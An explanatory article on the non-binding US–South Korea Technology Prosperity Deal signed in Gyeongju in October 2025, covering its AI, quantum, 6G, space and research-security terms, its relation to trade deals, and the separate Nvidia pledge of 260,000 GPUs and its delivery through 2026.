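# The US–South Korea Technology Prosperity Deal of October 2025

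## What was signed in Gyeongju, and by whom

The US–South Korea Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum of understanding on cooperation in science and technology. The two governments signed it on 29 October 2025 in Gyeongju, a city in south-eastern South Korea, during the annual meetings of the 21-economy Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). President Donald Trump was there on a state visit to South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. The memorandum covers artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technology, biotechnology, sixth-generation mobile networks (6G), space and research security (preventing sensitive research from being stolen or passed to rival states). It is not legally binding and commits no money.

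Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), signed for the United States. Bae Kyung-hoon, who is also deputy prime minister, signed for South Korea as minister of science and ICT. The White House names both in *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*. Some Korean reports instead listed Kratsios and Ha Jung-woo as the participants, but they were published that morning, before the ceremony.

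Ha, then Lee's senior secretary for AI policy and future planning, did not sign. At the ceremony, Ha said that the two countries had put "direction over speed, trust over control, and cooperation over competition", as reported in English in New Kerala's *US-South Korea Tech Deal* (2025). Financial News' *Republic of Korea and United States to Strengthen Cooperation in Emerging Technologies* (2025), which carried the science ministry's account, said that Ha and Kratsios would meet right after the ceremony to discuss how to carry out the memorandum. The US–Korea Joint Committee on Science and Technology, a ministerial body under Bae and Kratsios, would then take up the work in Washington in 2026.

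### A memorandum without legal force

"Technology Prosperity Deal" is the White House's name for the memorandums it signed with Britain in September 2025, Japan on 28 October and South Korea on 29 October. Each lists fields in which the two sides intend to work together but does not oblige them to do so.

The White House calls the memoranda "bilateral agreements", but they are not international agreements in the formal sense because they do not bind the countries that signed them. Cole Donovan, who worked on international science at OSTP and the State Department before moving to the Federation of American Scientists, explained this to the American Institute of Physics' news service (McKenzie, *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, 2025). He compared the memoranda to the non-binding quantum cooperation statements that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration signed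 with other governments.

The memorandum's wording is weaker than that of a formal agreement. In the U.S. Department of Energy's copy of the US–Korean *Agreement Relating to Scientific and Technical Cooperation*, "Parties" "shall" promote cooperation. The memorandum has "Participants" who "intend to collaborate closely", as quoted in Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU* (2025). Unlike a party that fails to do what it "shall" do, a participant that drops an intention is not in breach. Either government can also end the memorandum by written notice, according to Hoodline's AI-assisted summary. Consistent with this, the Office of the Federal Register files the text among the president's joint statements, under the title *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding*, and notes that no original was available for checking the contents.

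The memorandum can still be useful, because governments often use such documents to tell their own agencies what to work on. Donovan thought that significant collaboration could follow if both sides gave it enough support. But any new project might still have to go through a full proposal and review process in each country, so it "could be years" before anyone saw a tangible result. Earlier in 2025 the State Department had also abolished its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, which negotiated and oversaw thousands of scientific agreements, and it was unclear who in Washington, other than OSTP, would follow up on the memorandum.

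### What the memorandum is not

South Korea and the United States already had a formal science and technology agreement, which they extended in 2023 for ten years. The new memorandum leaves it in place; Donovan said that its drafters designed it not to conflict with existing agreements. Korean coverage did not always distinguish between the two. Bloomingbit's *Korea-U.S. governments sign new agreement after 10 years*, for example, grouped the memorandum with the science agreement of 1992, the nuclear agreement of 2015 and the space agreement of 2016, which all had legal force, unlike the memorandum.

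Under the tariff and investment deal, South Korea pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The two governments put that pledge into a separate memorandum, and South Korea's industry ministry announced its signing on 14 November, as The Korea Times reported in *S. Korea, US sign MOU on $350 bil. investment pledge* (2025). The Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026) points out that the threat of tariffs enforces this memorandum, under which Washington picks the projects, Seoul pays for them, and 90 per cent of the returns go to the United States once the projects break even. Neither memorandum is a treaty, and the technology memorandum has no comparable means of enforcement.

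The Joint Fact Sheet, which the two governments issued in November 2025, summarises what Trump and Lee agreed on tariffs, investment, security and digital rules. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) splits the $350 billion into $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other investment, and sets a general tariff of 15 per cent on Korean goods, or the ordinary rate where that is higher. It also names AI and quantum computing among the sectors for Korean investment, which is probably one reason press reports conflate it with the technology memorandum.

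The memorandum did not create the purchases and pledges that companies made that week, including the supply of Nvidia processors announced two days after the signing. Those are commercial commitments, but the White House did little to distinguish them from the memorandum. Its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Brings Home More Billion Dollar Deals* (2025), promised "American leadership in the technology revolution" in the same sentence as energy and shipping, then went straight on to Korean Air's purchase of 103 Boeing aircraft for $36.2 billion.

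### What each government wanted

The memorandum was part of a larger US policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, made international diplomacy one of its pillars. In Tokyo on 28 October, Kratsios said, "We reject global governance of AI innovation", and offered bilateral agreements as the foundation of shared security and prosperity. Under this approach, the United States would settle standards, exports and the protection of technology with individual allies rather than look to a world body for rules on AI.

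China was pushing the other way in the same week. At the end of the APEC leaders' meeting, which Trump had left Korea without attending, President Xi Jinping argued for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Korea Economic Institute, in *South Korea's Policy Progress from APEC 2025*, took this as a bid for a more prominent role while the American president was away. (The institute works in Washington as a registered agent of a South Korean public research body, so it has its own reasons to regret an American absence.)

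The commercial aim was to sell American AI abroad. US officials speak of exporting the "AI stack", the layers of an AI system that suppliers can sell together: chips, data centres, models, software, applications and the standards they follow. In *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, a note for clients of the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, Heidlage and Ngiow call promoting these exports the administration's core objective in both the Korean and Japanese deals. They also see the deals as a way to align the two countries' industrial spending more closely with American strategy towards China. In its announcement, the White House also said, more specifically, that it wanted South Korea to reduce the burdens on technology companies and digital platforms.

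South Korean officials described the memorandum as a step up for their country. Ha said that joint research and joint exports of the full stack would help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers, and spoke of strengthening "technological sovereignty". Bae emphasized investment, presenting the memorandum as a successor to earlier ones with OpenAI and the asset manager BlackRock, and hoped for more American money and more exchange of researchers. These hopes are in some tension with the American ones, because South Korea wants its own AI industry and the United States wants to sell it American AI. Both can agree to "promoting exports" as long as neither has to specify whose chips and models go into the package.

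South Korea also had a grievance about being on the US Department of Energy's sensitive country list. Researchers from listed countries face extra checks before they can visit the department's laboratories or work with them. The department added South Korea in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and placed it in the lowest category. The listing became public only in March and took effect in April. It upset South Koreans, who regard their country as one of America's closest allies. The South Korean foreign ministry attributed the listing to security problems involving the department's laboratories and denied that it reflected a change in foreign policy.

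The memorandum's promises of basic research and personnel exchanges therefore mattered in Seoul for more than their scientific value. Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. to Jointly Foster AI, Quantum, Space, and Bio* (2025) reported that they appeared to have relieved much of the concern over the listing. That was premature, since the article was written before the ceremony. OSTP signed the memorandum, but the Department of Energy keeps the list. Seoul could reasonably hope for a channel to show that its research security was good enough.

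### The British and Japanese deals

All three Technology Prosperity Deals provide for cooperation on AI, quantum technology, 6G and research security, and promote exports of the full AI stack. They also link the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models and works on standards, with its counterpart in the partner country. All three are non-binding and unfunded.

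Heidlage and Ngiow found the Korean and Japanese texts nearly identical in structure and scope. Both cover space and pharmaceutical supply chains. The Japanese text, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), goes further on telecommunications, with undersea cables and Open RAN (mobile network equipment that works across different makers' products). It also has a section on fusion energy, which the British deal covers too but the Korean one does not. Only the Korean deal has the plan for a Korean satellite navigation system compatible with GPS, the place for a small Korean satellite on NASA's Artemis II mission, and a commitment to Fostering the Future Together, Melania Trump's initiative on children and technology. The White House's complaint about barriers to data hosting is also specific to Korea. According to the White House's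 *The Republic of Korea Joins First Lady Melania Trump's Fostering the Future* (2025), South Korea was the first country to join the initiative through such a deal, though the Japanese text also has a line on children's education.

Britain's deal differs in having a condition, which turned out to matter more than any of these topics. According to the third section of the White House's text, the British *Memorandum of Understanding*, which the two governments signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025, "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. Even the six-month period for setting up a ministerial working group starts only when the memorandum becomes operative.

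On 16 December, less than three months after the signing, Washington suspended its deal with Britain. Kratsios wrote on X that Britain must first make "substantial progress" on trade, according to *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). American officials were unhappy with British digital regulation and with rules on food and industrial goods. His post cited Section III, according to *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (Xinhua, in China Daily, 2025), so he did not need the termination clause, which can require 180 days' notice.

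The deal has since been only partly revived. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks restarted in February 2026 but stalled over Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax, a 2 per cent levy on what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. In August the Trump administration threatened 100 per cent tariffs over the tax, insisting this was "not a bluff", and the British government said it was willing to discuss the matter (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). By late October the outcome was still uncertain. Companies had meanwhile abandoned some of the £31 billion of investments they had announced alongside the deal.

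South Korea's position is slightly better than Britain's on paper. The Japanese memorandum took effect on signature, with no trade condition, and by Hoodline's account the Korean one did too, so Kratsios would have no Section III to cite. But this gives South Korea little protection. The memorandum commits no money and creates no legal duties, so the United States could still stop the deal by not attending meetings. The dispute that stopped the British deal was partly about how an ally regulates American technology companies, and Washington had demands of South Korea on the same subject from the day of the signing.

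## What the memorandum says, and what it leaves out

The memorandum is three pages long, according to the Office of the Federal Register, and is mostly about fields in which the two governments intend to work together. Financial News reported that South Korea's science ministry grouped these fields under two headings, "Accelerating AI Applications and Innovation" and "Trusted Technology Leadership". The second covers nearly everything outside the first. Washington's demand about technology companies does not fit easily under either heading, and the two governments presented it very differently.

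### The clause on technology companies and data

The White House lists this demand first among its Korean terms. It says the two governments will try to reduce the "operational burdens" on technology companies and "digital application platforms", especially by "removing barriers to innovative data hosting architectures".

The White House does not define any of these phrases. Presumably, "digital application platforms" means services such as app stores, search engines and online marketplaces, and "operational burdens" means the cost of complying with Korean rules. A data hosting architecture is how a company stores its data, whether on its own servers in South Korea, in a cloud provider's data centre there, or across machines in several countries. A large American cloud company usually wants to serve many countries from the same systems. A rule that requires certain data to stay inside South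 Korea, or on machines that no other customer uses, prevents this.

According to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea and US to Cooperate on Advanced Technologies* (2025), Bloomberg was more explicit in its preview of the deal and expected the two sides to relax restrictions on storing and using data across borders. One such case was Google's request to export high-precision map data, which the South Korean government was still reviewing in November 2025, as ITIF's *US-South Korea Pact Pressures Approval of Google's High-Precision Map Transfer* (2025) reports.

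The science ministry's account, as carried by Financial News, Asia Business Daily and Bloomingbit, has no such clause and does not mention platforms or data hosting. The nearest thing in it is an "innovation-friendly" policy framework for AI. The White House may have moved a minor point to the top of its list, but more likely the ministry left out an unwelcome one. Bloomberg reported the item before the ceremony, drawing on an American official, so Washington did not add it afterwards. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Safeguarding U.S. Companies from Unfair South Korean Competition Policies* noted in June 2025 that President Lee had spoken in favour of tougher platform rules, including a Platform Competition Promotion Act. It would therefore have been awkward to announce at home a promise to ease the burden on American platforms.

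Still, the White House's text of the memorandum does not name a Korean law or say that South Korea will repeal anything. The Joint Fact Sheet, issued two weeks later, is much firmer. In it, both governments "commit to ensure" that American companies do not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital services. The White House's text of the fact sheet mentions network usage fees (payments that Korean internet providers want from heavy users of their networks, such as video services) and online platform regulations. It also includes a promise to make it easier to transfer location, reinsurance and personal data across borders. The fact sheet is therefore a better guide than the memorandum to what South Korea conceded on platforms, and the later dispute over Korean platform rules has mostly been about the fact sheet's promises.

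### What the AI terms would mean in practice

Hoodline quotes the sentence that sets out the memorandum's main AI aims. The participants intend to collaborate on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", exports of "trusted AI technology stacks", "AI-ready datasets", industry standards, children's digital wellbeing and the enforcement of technology protection. Most of these phrases need explanation.

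A policy framework that favours innovation regulates AI lightly, or at least predictably. Bloomingbit described the purpose as smoothing out differences between the two countries' AI policies. South Korea had passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, due to take effect in January 2026, while the United States had no federal equivalent. The term does not require either government to change a rule, but it gives American officials an occasion to comment on how Seoul writes the detailed rules under its law. It could also help Korean companies, which would rather not build a different product for each country.

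The memorandum is more specific on exports. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the Japanese and Korean texts both promote exports of the full stack, and that the Korean one also mentions exploring joint export deals "across Asia and beyond", so that the region adopts a shared AI ecosystem. For example, a South-East Asian government might buy a data centre with American processors, Korean memory chips, a model from either country and a Korean company to run it. Such a deal would differ from Nvidia's sales to South Korea, which are exports of one layer to an ally and involve no third country. But "explore" is a weak commitment, and the accounts of the memorandum name no buyer, product or source of finance.

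The word "trusted" narrows the offer, because American officials generally use it for suppliers outside China's reach. Asia Business Daily thought the plan for a regional ecosystem was made with China in mind. The newspaper also reported that, before the APEC summit, Premier Li Qiang urged South Korea and Japan to cooperate more in science and technology, which it interpreted as wariness of American-centred arrangements. The export plan is part of a campaign Washington had already begun. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) told an audience in Incheon that August that the United States meant to remain the leader in AI and to be "the global partner of choice".

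AI-ready datasets are collections of data that developers can use without months of preparation, because the records are already consistently formatted and labeled, with their origins documented and the question of who may use them settled. Hospital images, weather records and factory sensor readings are plausible candidates, but the published accounts do not say which data the governments have in mind. They also do not say whether the two countries would pool their data or each prepare its own. Pooling would be more useful to researchers, but it would raise the same question about moving data abroad that makes the hosting clause contentious.

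"Technology protection" mostly means export controls and their enforcement. Bloomberg's preview referred to stronger export controls on AI, and Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* lists "enforcement of compute protection" among the plans. "Compute" is the processing power that AI systems need, which comes mainly from advanced GPUs (graphics processing units). The simplest form of enforcement is to stop a shipment of GPUs to a forbidden buyer. Remote access is harder to control. Kim (2026), in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, points out that a customer can use a data centre's processors from another country, while export control systems are designed around goods crossing a border. Enforcement would then mean asking Korean data centre operators who their customers are. South Korea would bear much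 of that burden, as it is building data centres and trades heavily with China.

### The AI safety institutes turn to measurement

The White House says the deal will refocus the partnership between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Korea AI Safety Institute on "metrology and standards innovation".

Metrology is the science of measurement. In AI, it involves checking whether a test measures the intended ability, how much the score varies across repeated runs, and whether two laboratories get the same result from the same model. A standard then sets the method, so that a result from South Korea can be used in the United States.

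"Refocus" implies that the partnership is moving away from something, presumably safety. In May 2024 both governments joined the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which praised the new AI safety institutes for their work on safety research, testing and guidance. The American body was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The White House uses the same wording about Japan's institute, so the change reflects American policy and was probably not a Korean request.

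The consequences for safety testing are mixed. Testers badly need better ways to measure what models can do. If one team finds that the model it tested can help a novice break into a computer network, and another team finds that its model cannot, a government needs to know whether the models differ or only the tests do. Joint work on methods would help answer that question, and any tester could use the results.

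A programme on measurement can run for years without anyone examining a particular new model. Neither the White House's summary nor the ministry's account mentions joint tests before a model's release, access to unreleased models or an exchange of findings about dangerous abilities. The memorandum forbids none of this, and CAISI continues to test models. But the institutes have no clear instruction to test together, so if they want to, they will have to justify it as work on standards.

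The memorandum does not drop safety altogether. Digital Watch lists "safety standards" among the AI plans, and the ministry spoke of promoting "safe AI innovation". The White House's summary of the Korean terms mentions safety only in the Korean institute's name. Standards also have a commercial use because they are part of the stack the two countries hope to sell. A third-country buyer that adopts American and Korean test methods will find it easier to buy American and Korean products.

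### Quantum technology, 6G, medicines and research

Quantum technology uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales for computing, communication and sensing. The two governments had already signed a statement on it in April 2023, during a state visit by Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, according to the National Quantum Initiative's *The United States and Republic of Korea Sign Joint Statement* (2023). The memorandum adds some detail, including, according to Digital Watch, standards that let the two countries' quantum equipment work together, closer ties between institutions and secure supply chains. The emphasis differs again, as the White House writes of "protecting quantum technologies" while the ministry wrote of quantum innovation. In August 2026 the science ministry and the US Department of Energy agreed in a separate statement to set up a joint quantum committee.

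The White House lists quantum protection alongside research security, which in the memorandum covers shared analysis of threats and training for universities and companies. This might mean teaching a university to check who is paying a visiting researcher, or warning a laboratory that a foreign company has been approaching its staff. The Department of Energy's sensitive country list gives South Korea a reason to do this well.

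Research security also limits the memorandum's promise on basic research. In the text Hoodline quotes, the two sides intend to expand "participation and collaboration in large-scale projects" and to support exchanges among researchers. These projects could include particle accelerators and telescopes, which are too expensive for most countries to build alone. But every exchange passes through the security checks that the two sides also intend to strengthen. Those checks will affect how welcome Korean scientists feel at American laboratories more than the wording about exchanges will.

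On 6G, which is due around 2030, the governments plan to coordinate their work on standards with industry and to build supply chains whose parts work together. The timing matters because companies are still settling the standards. A firm whose patented method becomes part of the standard can collect royalties from everyone who makes the equipment, and both countries would prefer that those firms not be Chinese. South Korea has more to offer in 6G than in most of the other fields, since Samsung makes network equipment as well as phones.

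The term on biotechnology and pharmaceuticals aims for "resilient" supply chains, which in practice means that a factory closure or an export ban in one country should not leave patients elsewhere without a drug. The available descriptions do not name any medicines, stockpiles or factories. The memorandum also leaves out drug tariffs, which are covered in the Joint Fact Sheet. There, the United States says it intends to cap any national security tariffs on Korean pharmaceuticals at 15 per cent.

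### Space and children

The space terms are the most concrete in the memorandum, largely because much of the work was already under way. For example, NASA (2025) had announced in May, almost six months before the signing, that the small satellite, K-RadCube, would fly on Artemis II, the mission to send astronauts around the Moon. K-RadCube is a CubeSat about the size of a shoebox. It carries a radiation detector, made of material that mimics human tissue, to measure radiation at different heights in the Van Allen belts, the zones of charged particles around the Earth that astronauts must cross on the way to the Moon.

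The Korea Positioning System, South Korea's planned counterpart to the American Global Positioning System (GPS), is older still. SpaceNews reported in 2021 that the country would spend 4 trillion won, then about $3.56 billion, on seven new satellites by 2035. The United States promised that year to support the system and make it more compatible with GPS. Officials had been discussing this since 2018, according to the two governments' joint statement on civil satellite navigation. Compatibility means that the two systems do not jam each other, and interoperability means that one receiver can combine their signals to fix its position more accurately. The memorandum renews this support under a different American president.

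It also refers to Commercial Lunar Payload Services, the programme through which NASA pays private companies to carry instruments to the Moon. A Korean instrument now has a place on an American lander due to fly in 2030, as Asia Business Daily's *Korea-U.S. Space Alliance Advances to Lunar Missions* reported in April 2026. McKenzie also lists possible partnerships on "low earth orbit destinations", the commercial space stations that American companies hope to build.

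The governments agreed only to "engage in discussions" about AI programmes for children's education, including through Melania Trump's initiative, Fostering the Future Together. The White House says the purpose is to help children do well in a digital world and to prepare them for work. The memorandum's phrase "digital wellbeing" suggests protection from online harm as well. A school could easily pursue one of these aims at the expense of the other. The ministry's account, as Financial News reported it, left out the first lady's initiative.

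### Semiconductors and nuclear energy

Semiconductors and nuclear energy are not among the deal's fields, although some descriptions include them. The White House's summary, the science ministry's account and McKenzie's report do not list them, and neither do the subject headings that the Office of the Federal Register gave the text. In February 2026, when the two governments agreed to set up a working group to carry out the memorandum, Asia Business Daily listed its subjects as AI, research security, telecommunications, biotechnology, quantum technology, space and basic research. The memorandum covers chips indirectly, as the hardware layer of the AI stack. Fusion energy appears only in the Japanese and British deals.

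The mistake is easy to make because Trump and Lee discussed both subjects in the same weeks, though their agreements on them are in other documents. Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. Sign 'Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD)'* also mentions nuclear energy as an area in which the countries have cooperated since their 1992 science agreement, and a quick reader could take this for a term of the new document.

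The Joint Fact Sheet covers chip tariffs but sets no rate. If the United States imposes national security tariffs on semiconductors or the machines that make them, it "intends" to give South Korea terms no less favourable than those in a future agreement covering at least as much chip trade. The United States decides which agreements qualify. South Korean officials took this to mean an agreement with Taiwan, as Asia Business Daily's *Auto Tariffs Cut to 15% May Be Retroactive from November 1* reported. A promise of equal treatment with South Korea's main competitor is valuable to Samsung and SK hynix, but the rate would depend on a negotiation in which South Korea takes no part. In June 2026, Semafor's *Trumpworld connections are fueling Coupang's clash with South Korea* reported that Trump's advisers said the wider trade deal would remain impeded until the two countries settled a dispute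 over Coupang, an American-listed online retailer that does most of its business in South Korea.

The fact sheet also covers uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Washington has long restricted both in South Korea because they can produce material for bombs as well as power stations. According to the White House's text, the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing, subject to American law and the "123 agreement", which governs nuclear trade between the two countries. This does not yet permit South Korea to enrich uranium, and the fact sheet gives no date for the end of the process.

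It goes further on submarines, stating that the United States "has given approval" for South Korea to build nuclear-powered attack submarines, but the two sides still have to find a way to supply the fuel. The June issue of the Korea Economic Institute's *Korea Policy* (2026) still discussed the submarines as a new frontier for the alliance.

The two governments signed a separate memorandum on civil nuclear exports in January 2025, before Trump took office. According to the Department of Energy's *Joint Statement of the United States of America* (2025), the signatories were the American energy and state departments and the Korean trade and foreign ministries. Different agencies, OSTP and the Korean science ministry, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal. Neither runs its country's nuclear trade, which is a simple reason why the deal omits the subject.

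The summit's business deals did include a nuclear project. The White House's fact sheet on the visit lists a uranium enrichment project at Piketon, Ohio, involving the American company Centrus, the state-owned Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power and the trading company POSCO International. The enrichment would take place in the United States, so the project could give Korean reactors another source of fuel without giving South Korea any right to enrich uranium at home.

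In August 2026, the two countries agreed to expand cooperation in "nuclear and high-energy physics", as The Korea Times' *Korea, US agree to expand cooperation in nuclear, high-energy physics* (2026) reported. That agreement concerns research into atomic nuclei and particles and has no bearing on power stations, enrichment or submarines.

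## The Nvidia chips announced two days later

On 31 October 2025, two days after the signing, the American chip designer Nvidia announced that the South Korean government and four Korean companies would deploy more than 260,000 of its GPUs. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met President Lee in Gyeongju that day. According to *Korea secures 260,000 Nvidia GPUs for AI push* (Jo, 2025), the meeting also included Lee Jae-yong of Samsung Electronics, Chey Tae-won of SK Group, Chung Euisun of Hyundai Motor Group and Lee Hae-jin, the founder of the internet company Naver. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon also attended.

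The pledge of 260,000 GPUs was larger than Nvidia's earlier pledges of 120,000 to Britain and 100,000 to Germany, according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia bets big on Korea's AI future with 260,000 Blackwell processors*. South Korea then had about 65,000 of the company's AI chips, according to Oninvest's *Nvidia to deploy 260,000 AI chips in South Korea, quintupling capacity*, so the plan would bring the total to about 325,000. Ha Jung-woo gave a rounder total of 300,000 and said this would put South Korea third in the world, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia to Supply South Korea With Over 260,000 AI Chips* (2025). But Ha was repeating what Huang, who was selling the chips, had said in a closed meeting.

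### Who would get the chips

| Buyer | GPUs | Main planned uses |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean government | 50,000 | Computing for researchers, start-ups and companies; Korean language models |
| Samsung Electronics | 50,000 | Chip design and production; home robots |
| SK Group | 50,000 | Chip production; cloud services for manufacturers |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Self-driving cars, factories and robots |
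| Naver Cloud | 60,000 | AI models for industries such as shipbuilding; services for the public |
| **Total** | **260,000** | |

The four companies account for 210,000 of the chips, or 81 per cent. Most of the chips were therefore for private industry, although news reports often described them as South Korea's national supply.

Samsung and SK also sell Nvidia the memory chips that go into its GPUs. Both planned to use the GPUs to run "digital twins" of their factories, computer models where engineers can test a change before making it on the production line. The Korea Daily reported that SK set aside about 2,000 of its GPUs for a cloud service that other manufacturers could use, and some of the rest for a data centre in Ulsan. A $3 billion investment in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines such as cars and robots, included the value of Hyundai's GPUs.

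Nvidia (2025) said that the government's 50,000 GPUs would go to the National AI Computing Center, a planned state-led facility, and to three Korean companies, NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud. The Korea Herald's *How 260,000 Nvidia chips could redefine Korea's AI ambitions* reported that all of them would go to the national centre. The government's current plan is closer to Nvidia's account, since it plans to obtain only 15,000 through the centre and buy the other 35,000 directly. Besides hosting some of the government's GPUs, Naver Cloud is buying 60,000 of its own.

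### What Nvidia left open

The quantities were less firm than the headlines suggested. Nvidia's release listed "over 50,000" GPUs for the government in its summary but "up to 50,000" further down, turning a minimum into a maximum. Martin's post on the company's blog, *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*, also used "up to" for Samsung, SK and Hyundai. SK was designing a site that "can host" more than 50,000 GPUs, which does not commit it to installing that many. Naver's plans came under a memorandum of understanding, according to Jo, so at least one of the commercial deals also began as a statement of intentions.

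Part of the government's share was also not new. Nvidia said this share would start with 13,000 GPUs at the three cloud companies and grow from there, and the science ministry was already paying for that first round from its 2025 budget.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea's Biggest Companies* (2025) noted that Nvidia did not disclose the financial terms. The widely repeated figure of $10 billion is a press estimate that has not been traced to Nvidia or a buyer. TechRepublic credited it to "local reports", and it matches the "up to 14 trillion won" that Cheon predicted in *Nvidia provides 260,000 GPUs to Korea*. A Chinese version of the story, 新浪网's *英伟达将为韩国供应26万块GPU 与三星电子、SK集团等巨头合作AI* (2026), credits the same amount to the South Korean news agency Yonhap.

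The $10 billion estimate is probably too low for the whole project. It works out at about 54 million won per GPU, while The Korea Herald gave a price of up to 100 million won ($70,000). According to 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*, the government spent 1.5 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs in 2025, or about 115 million won each, and budgeted 2.08 trillion won for 9,704 newer ones in 2026, or about 214 million won each. These figures include the cost of building the systems around the GPUs. At those rates, 260,000 installed GPUs would cost between 30 and 56 trillion won. The total may be lower because SK and Naver planned to include some cheaper models, but $10 billion could at best cover only the chips.

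The chips had no common delivery date either. Nvidia said only that the government's deployment would grow "over the next several years". TechRepublic expected deliveries to start in 2026 and continue through the decade, while CRN Asia, in *Why is Nvidia betting big on South Korea with 260,000 GPU deployments*, expected all the chips to be in place by late 2027.

### Was the supply part of the memorandum?

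The GPU plan was between Nvidia and its customers and was not part of the memorandum between the two governments. Neither government's summary of the memorandum mentions Nvidia or a quantity of chips. Nvidia's release does not mention the memorandum or any US government role in the sale.

Even so, people understandably connect the two announcements, which came in the same city in the same week and both involved the science ministry. Bae signed the memorandum and is quoted in Nvidia's release. His ministry is one of the buyers and signed a separate agreement with Hyundai and Nvidia on physical AI. The subjects also overlap, because Nvidia announced work with Korean partners on 6G and quantum computing. Most importantly, selling American chips to an ally is what the White House meant by promoting AI exports.

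Although the memorandum and the sale share an aim, the sale would most likely have gone ahead without the memorandum. Nvidia made its pledge to Germany without a Technology Prosperity Deal, and it had strong commercial reasons to sell to South Korea, whose companies make the memory it needs. The buyers' contracts would still stand if either government dropped the memorandum.

Amazon's pledge to spend $5 billion on cloud infrastructure in South Korea by 2031 is also separate from the memorandum, though the White House fact sheet on Trump's visit lists it directly below, under the same heading on technology. The pledge is a company's investment plan, and the White House counted it as a help to American exports even though the money goes into South Korea. It is probably a different commitment from SK's Ulsan data centre, which The Korea Daily described as a $5 billion joint project with Amazon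 Web Services, because that project was due for completion by 2027.

### What had arrived by late 2026

The government's purchases are the easiest to follow. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, told parliament on 9 November 2026 that 10,000 GPUs from the 2025 supplementary budget were in the country and in use. The 2026 purchases were then arriving (이, 2026, *정부, 젠슨황 논란에 "한국 GPU 확보 차질 없을 것"*). These are the 9,704 GPUs that Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the smaller cloud company Elice Group are installing for the government.

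On 13 November Bae said that the government had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 GPUs it was buying directly and expected the other 14,000 by early 2027. The ministry counts these GPUs as the number of Nvidia B200s that would have the same computing power (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*). Since the newest models are more powerful than a B200, the government could reach 35,000 with fewer physical chips. This is a sensible way to measure computing power, but it makes the total hard to compare with the 260,000 announced in 2025.

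Bae gave no such figure for the companies' 210,000. Few private installations have been reported. Blockchain News (2026), not a strong source, reported that Naver had completed a cluster of 4,000 B200s early in the year. Even if all of these count towards Naver's 60,000, they are only 7 per cent of it. Together with the government's 21,000, they make up about a tenth of the chips announced in Gyeongju. The companies may well have installed more without saying so publicly.

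Huang resigned on 12 November, after a scandal over his private life led to a board inquiry. The science ministry met Nvidia the next day, and Bae announced that the company still planned to supply all 260,000 GPUs. According to Nam (2026), in *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*, Elon Musk, whose companies buy from Nvidia, wrote of its deals in general that many had been "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" and that some would be lost. An industry official told Nam that verbal commitments might need review.

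The government's orders are fairly safe from this problem. Ryu told parliament that the government's purchasing agency has contracts with companies that supply Nvidia servers, such as Hewlett-Packard, rather than with Nvidia itself. But Daily Pioneer's *Seoul says Nvidia GPU supplies on track as Huang intelligence probe widens* (2026) reported that the ministry was still discussing prices and schedules with Nvidia's Korean arm. The companies' orders are harder to judge because their terms are private.

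### Idle chips, electricity and space

Only 51.8 per cent of the government's 10,104 allocated GPUs were in use in September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which cites the news agency Newsis. Almost 4,900 were idle, although the government had assigned the GPUs to 215 projects. When Ryu said the 10,000 were "in use", Ryu seems to have meant that the service was running, not that every chip was busy.

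Cost may be one reason that chips already installed have no users, which a shortage of electricity would not explain. In June, Korean AI companies said that the price of using GPUs and ease of access mattered more than how many the government secured, according to 메트로신문's *GPU 1만장 시대 열리지만…AI 기업들 "비용 부담은 여전"* (2026).

Electricity and space matter more for the companies' share. At Naver's data centre in Sejong, in central South Korea, 200 megawatts would serve about 100,000 GPUs, according to Nvidia's figures. That is 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 260,000 GPUs would need roughly 520 megawatts, around half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The chips in the 2025 plan are mostly an older type, so they might need less.

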